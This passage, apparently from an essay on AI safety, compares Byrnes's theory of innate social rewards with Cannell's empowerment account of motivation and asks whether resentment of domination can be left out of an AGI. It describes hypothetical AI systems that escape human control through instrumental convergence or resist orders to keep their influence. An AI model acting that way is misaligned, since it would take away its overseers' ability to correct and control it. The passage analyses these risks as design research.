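In Byrnes's theory, one mechanism produces the first and third rewards, and its sign flips depending on whether the brain regards the other person as a friend or an enemy. The second and fourth rewards are related in the same way. Designers could therefore remove both hostile rewards by fixing the setting at "friend". He expects the machine would still be able to oppose bullies, since it could work out how to stop them and sympathy for their victims would motivate it to do so.

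### Can resentment go and kindness stay?

Resentment of domination is not one of the four rewards, so fixing the setting might not remove it. Provocation may account for one part of reactance, the enjoyment of annoying a parent. But wanting approval could also produce resentment, because a person who takes pride in their work and wants others to respect them has a reason to mind a contemptuous order, even from a friend. Byrnes connects approval with status-seeking.

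Several findings suggest that the friendly and hostile sides of social life can be separated. Belyaev's foxes became much friendlier as they became less aggressive. Koestner and Losier found that reactive autonomy, the rebellious kind, had almost no correlation with reflective autonomy. Some people are kind without being touchy. Byrnes suspects that such differences arise because the same drives vary in strength from person to person. If so, designers could look for a combination that already exists in some people.

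But separating the drives might damage the ones worth keeping. Byrnes thinks people understand others' feelings partly by briefly simulating them. A machine that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others, so he considers giving it a very low level of spite, or making it spiteful only temporarily during training. He has also suggested that a sense of fairness may grow from the same innate reactions as jealousy. If so, a machine without jealousy might not care about fairness. This would be buttressing pleiotropy, with the unpleasant trait attached to the useful one.

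A reader of Byrnes's *Notes* made the stronger objection that the processes that produce alliances also tend to produce enemies, and that a system would increasingly resist attempts to separate the two as it became more capable. The reader offered little evidence. But Byrnes's setting applies to the innate reward, so a machine could still learn from experience that some people work against it. It would then have opponents, even if it took no pleasure in hurting them.

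Sympathy alone would also not always lead a machine to stop a bully. In the coercion game, an obedient target loses 3 units and the demander gains 3. A machine with equal sympathy for both would see no net harm, so it would not give up half a unit to stop the demander. To intervene, it would also have to count the target's humiliation, or object to coercion itself. Approval could supply that objection if the machine took pride in following human norms against bullying. Those norms exist partly because people resent being dominated, so the machine's objection would depend partly on human resentment, even if the machine felt none.

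Boehm thought people inherited tendencies to dominate, to submit and to resent domination. A designer who removed the resentment from a machine would also need to consider the other two tendencies. A machine with a strong tendency to submit, and no tendency to dominate or to resent domination, would be easy for any confident stranger to exploit unless it checked who had authority over it.

Byrnes's current favorite plan, though he expects it to fail, is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that enjoys resolving confusion and takes pride in honesty. He does not want a submissive machine, and this one would keep arguing when it thought someone was making an important mistake, even if that annoyed them. Its disposition is close to reflective autonomy. A reactant machine would be a less useful adviser, since it would disagree with people because they had pressured it, not because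 they were wrong.

A machine built without resentment might still disobey. Byrnes warns that if it cared too much about the future, it would try to escape human control to solve problems itself, and if it cared too little, it would not focus on what matters. The first risk is instrumental convergence, which can happen without anger. He hopes a balance is possible because some people seem to have found one, but admits that machines with the same drives may turn out differently, because people's drives develop in human bodies and cultures.

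### Cannell and Byrnes on empowerment

Designers can leave resentment out only if it is a separate drive, or at least part of one. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that much of human motivation comes from a single principle, empowerment, which means influence over what happens later. Reproduction lies so far in a baby's future that no brain could plan for it directly, but empowerment is useful for almost any goal and gives feedback much sooner. Cannell thinks it can account for curiosity, fun, and the desire for power, knowledge and status. The main exceptions are sexual attraction and the love and altruism that bind people to family and allies.

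Cannell points out that artificial agents driven only by approximations of empowerment do many sensible things, such as moving to the middle of rooms, picking up keys, opening doors and escaping from predators. He expects an agent to seek status too when its influence depends on other agents. On this view, nobody has to give a machine a desire for autonomy, because an agent that seeks empowerment will soon discover that being under someone's control reduces its empowerment.

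Byrnes disagrees in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, because empowerment sometimes conflicts with reproduction, most obviously when people have children to look after, and, more importantly, because a baby cannot work out which actions will empower it. Byrnes thinks evolution instead gave people many simple drives that tend to empower them. Fear of heights, for example, keeps them from falling off cliffs. People learn other useful behaviours, such as earning money, from experience.

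One of Byrnes's examples, a quick temper, is close to reactance. As in Frank's account of anger, it may gain a person influence by deterring others, even if the person never realises this. Calling the anger an approximation to empowerment explains why it was useful but very little about how it works. Byrnes thinks calling it an approximation to reproductive success would be just as accurate and informative.

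Cannell replies that babies don't need to calculate anything. He thinks they have a general learning signal that rewards control over whatever matters in their surroundings. A baby first learns to control its arms and legs. Later it discovers that its parents' beliefs and moods affect what happens to it, and tries to influence those in the same way. Cannell thinks the desire for status develops from this and is not innate, while Byrnes thinks it has an innate component.

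Some of the evidence on human autonomy fits each account. The babies who became upset when they lost control over a reward seem to have had something like Cannell's general signal. The adults who would give up more to avoid a stranger's choice than a coin flip are harder for him to explain, because the stranger and the coin took away the same control. He could answer that people learn from experience that strangers are more likely than coins to interfere again. To rule that out, researchers would need to find the same difference in children too young to have learned this.

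The disagreement affects what an artificial copy would be like. If Byrnes is right, anger at orders depends on particular innate reactions, which designers could leave out. A machine that had them would keep getting angry where anger achieved nothing, like the Lake Tahoe squirrels throwing sand at a snake. If Cannell is right, a machine that sought empowerment for itself would have no specific reaction to remove. But its resistance should be more flexible, and it should stop objecting to orders once it learned that they did not reduce its influence.

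Cannell's solution is to have the machine seek empowerment for people instead of for itself. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a simple version, in which an assistant tried to keep as many future states as possible within another agent's reach. Without knowing the other agent's goal, the assistant opened a door for that agent. When it planned far enough ahead, it also moved aside so that the other agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because the tunnel offered few options within that shorter horizon. A person blocked in this way would probably have been furious, even though the assistant was designed to protect their freedom.
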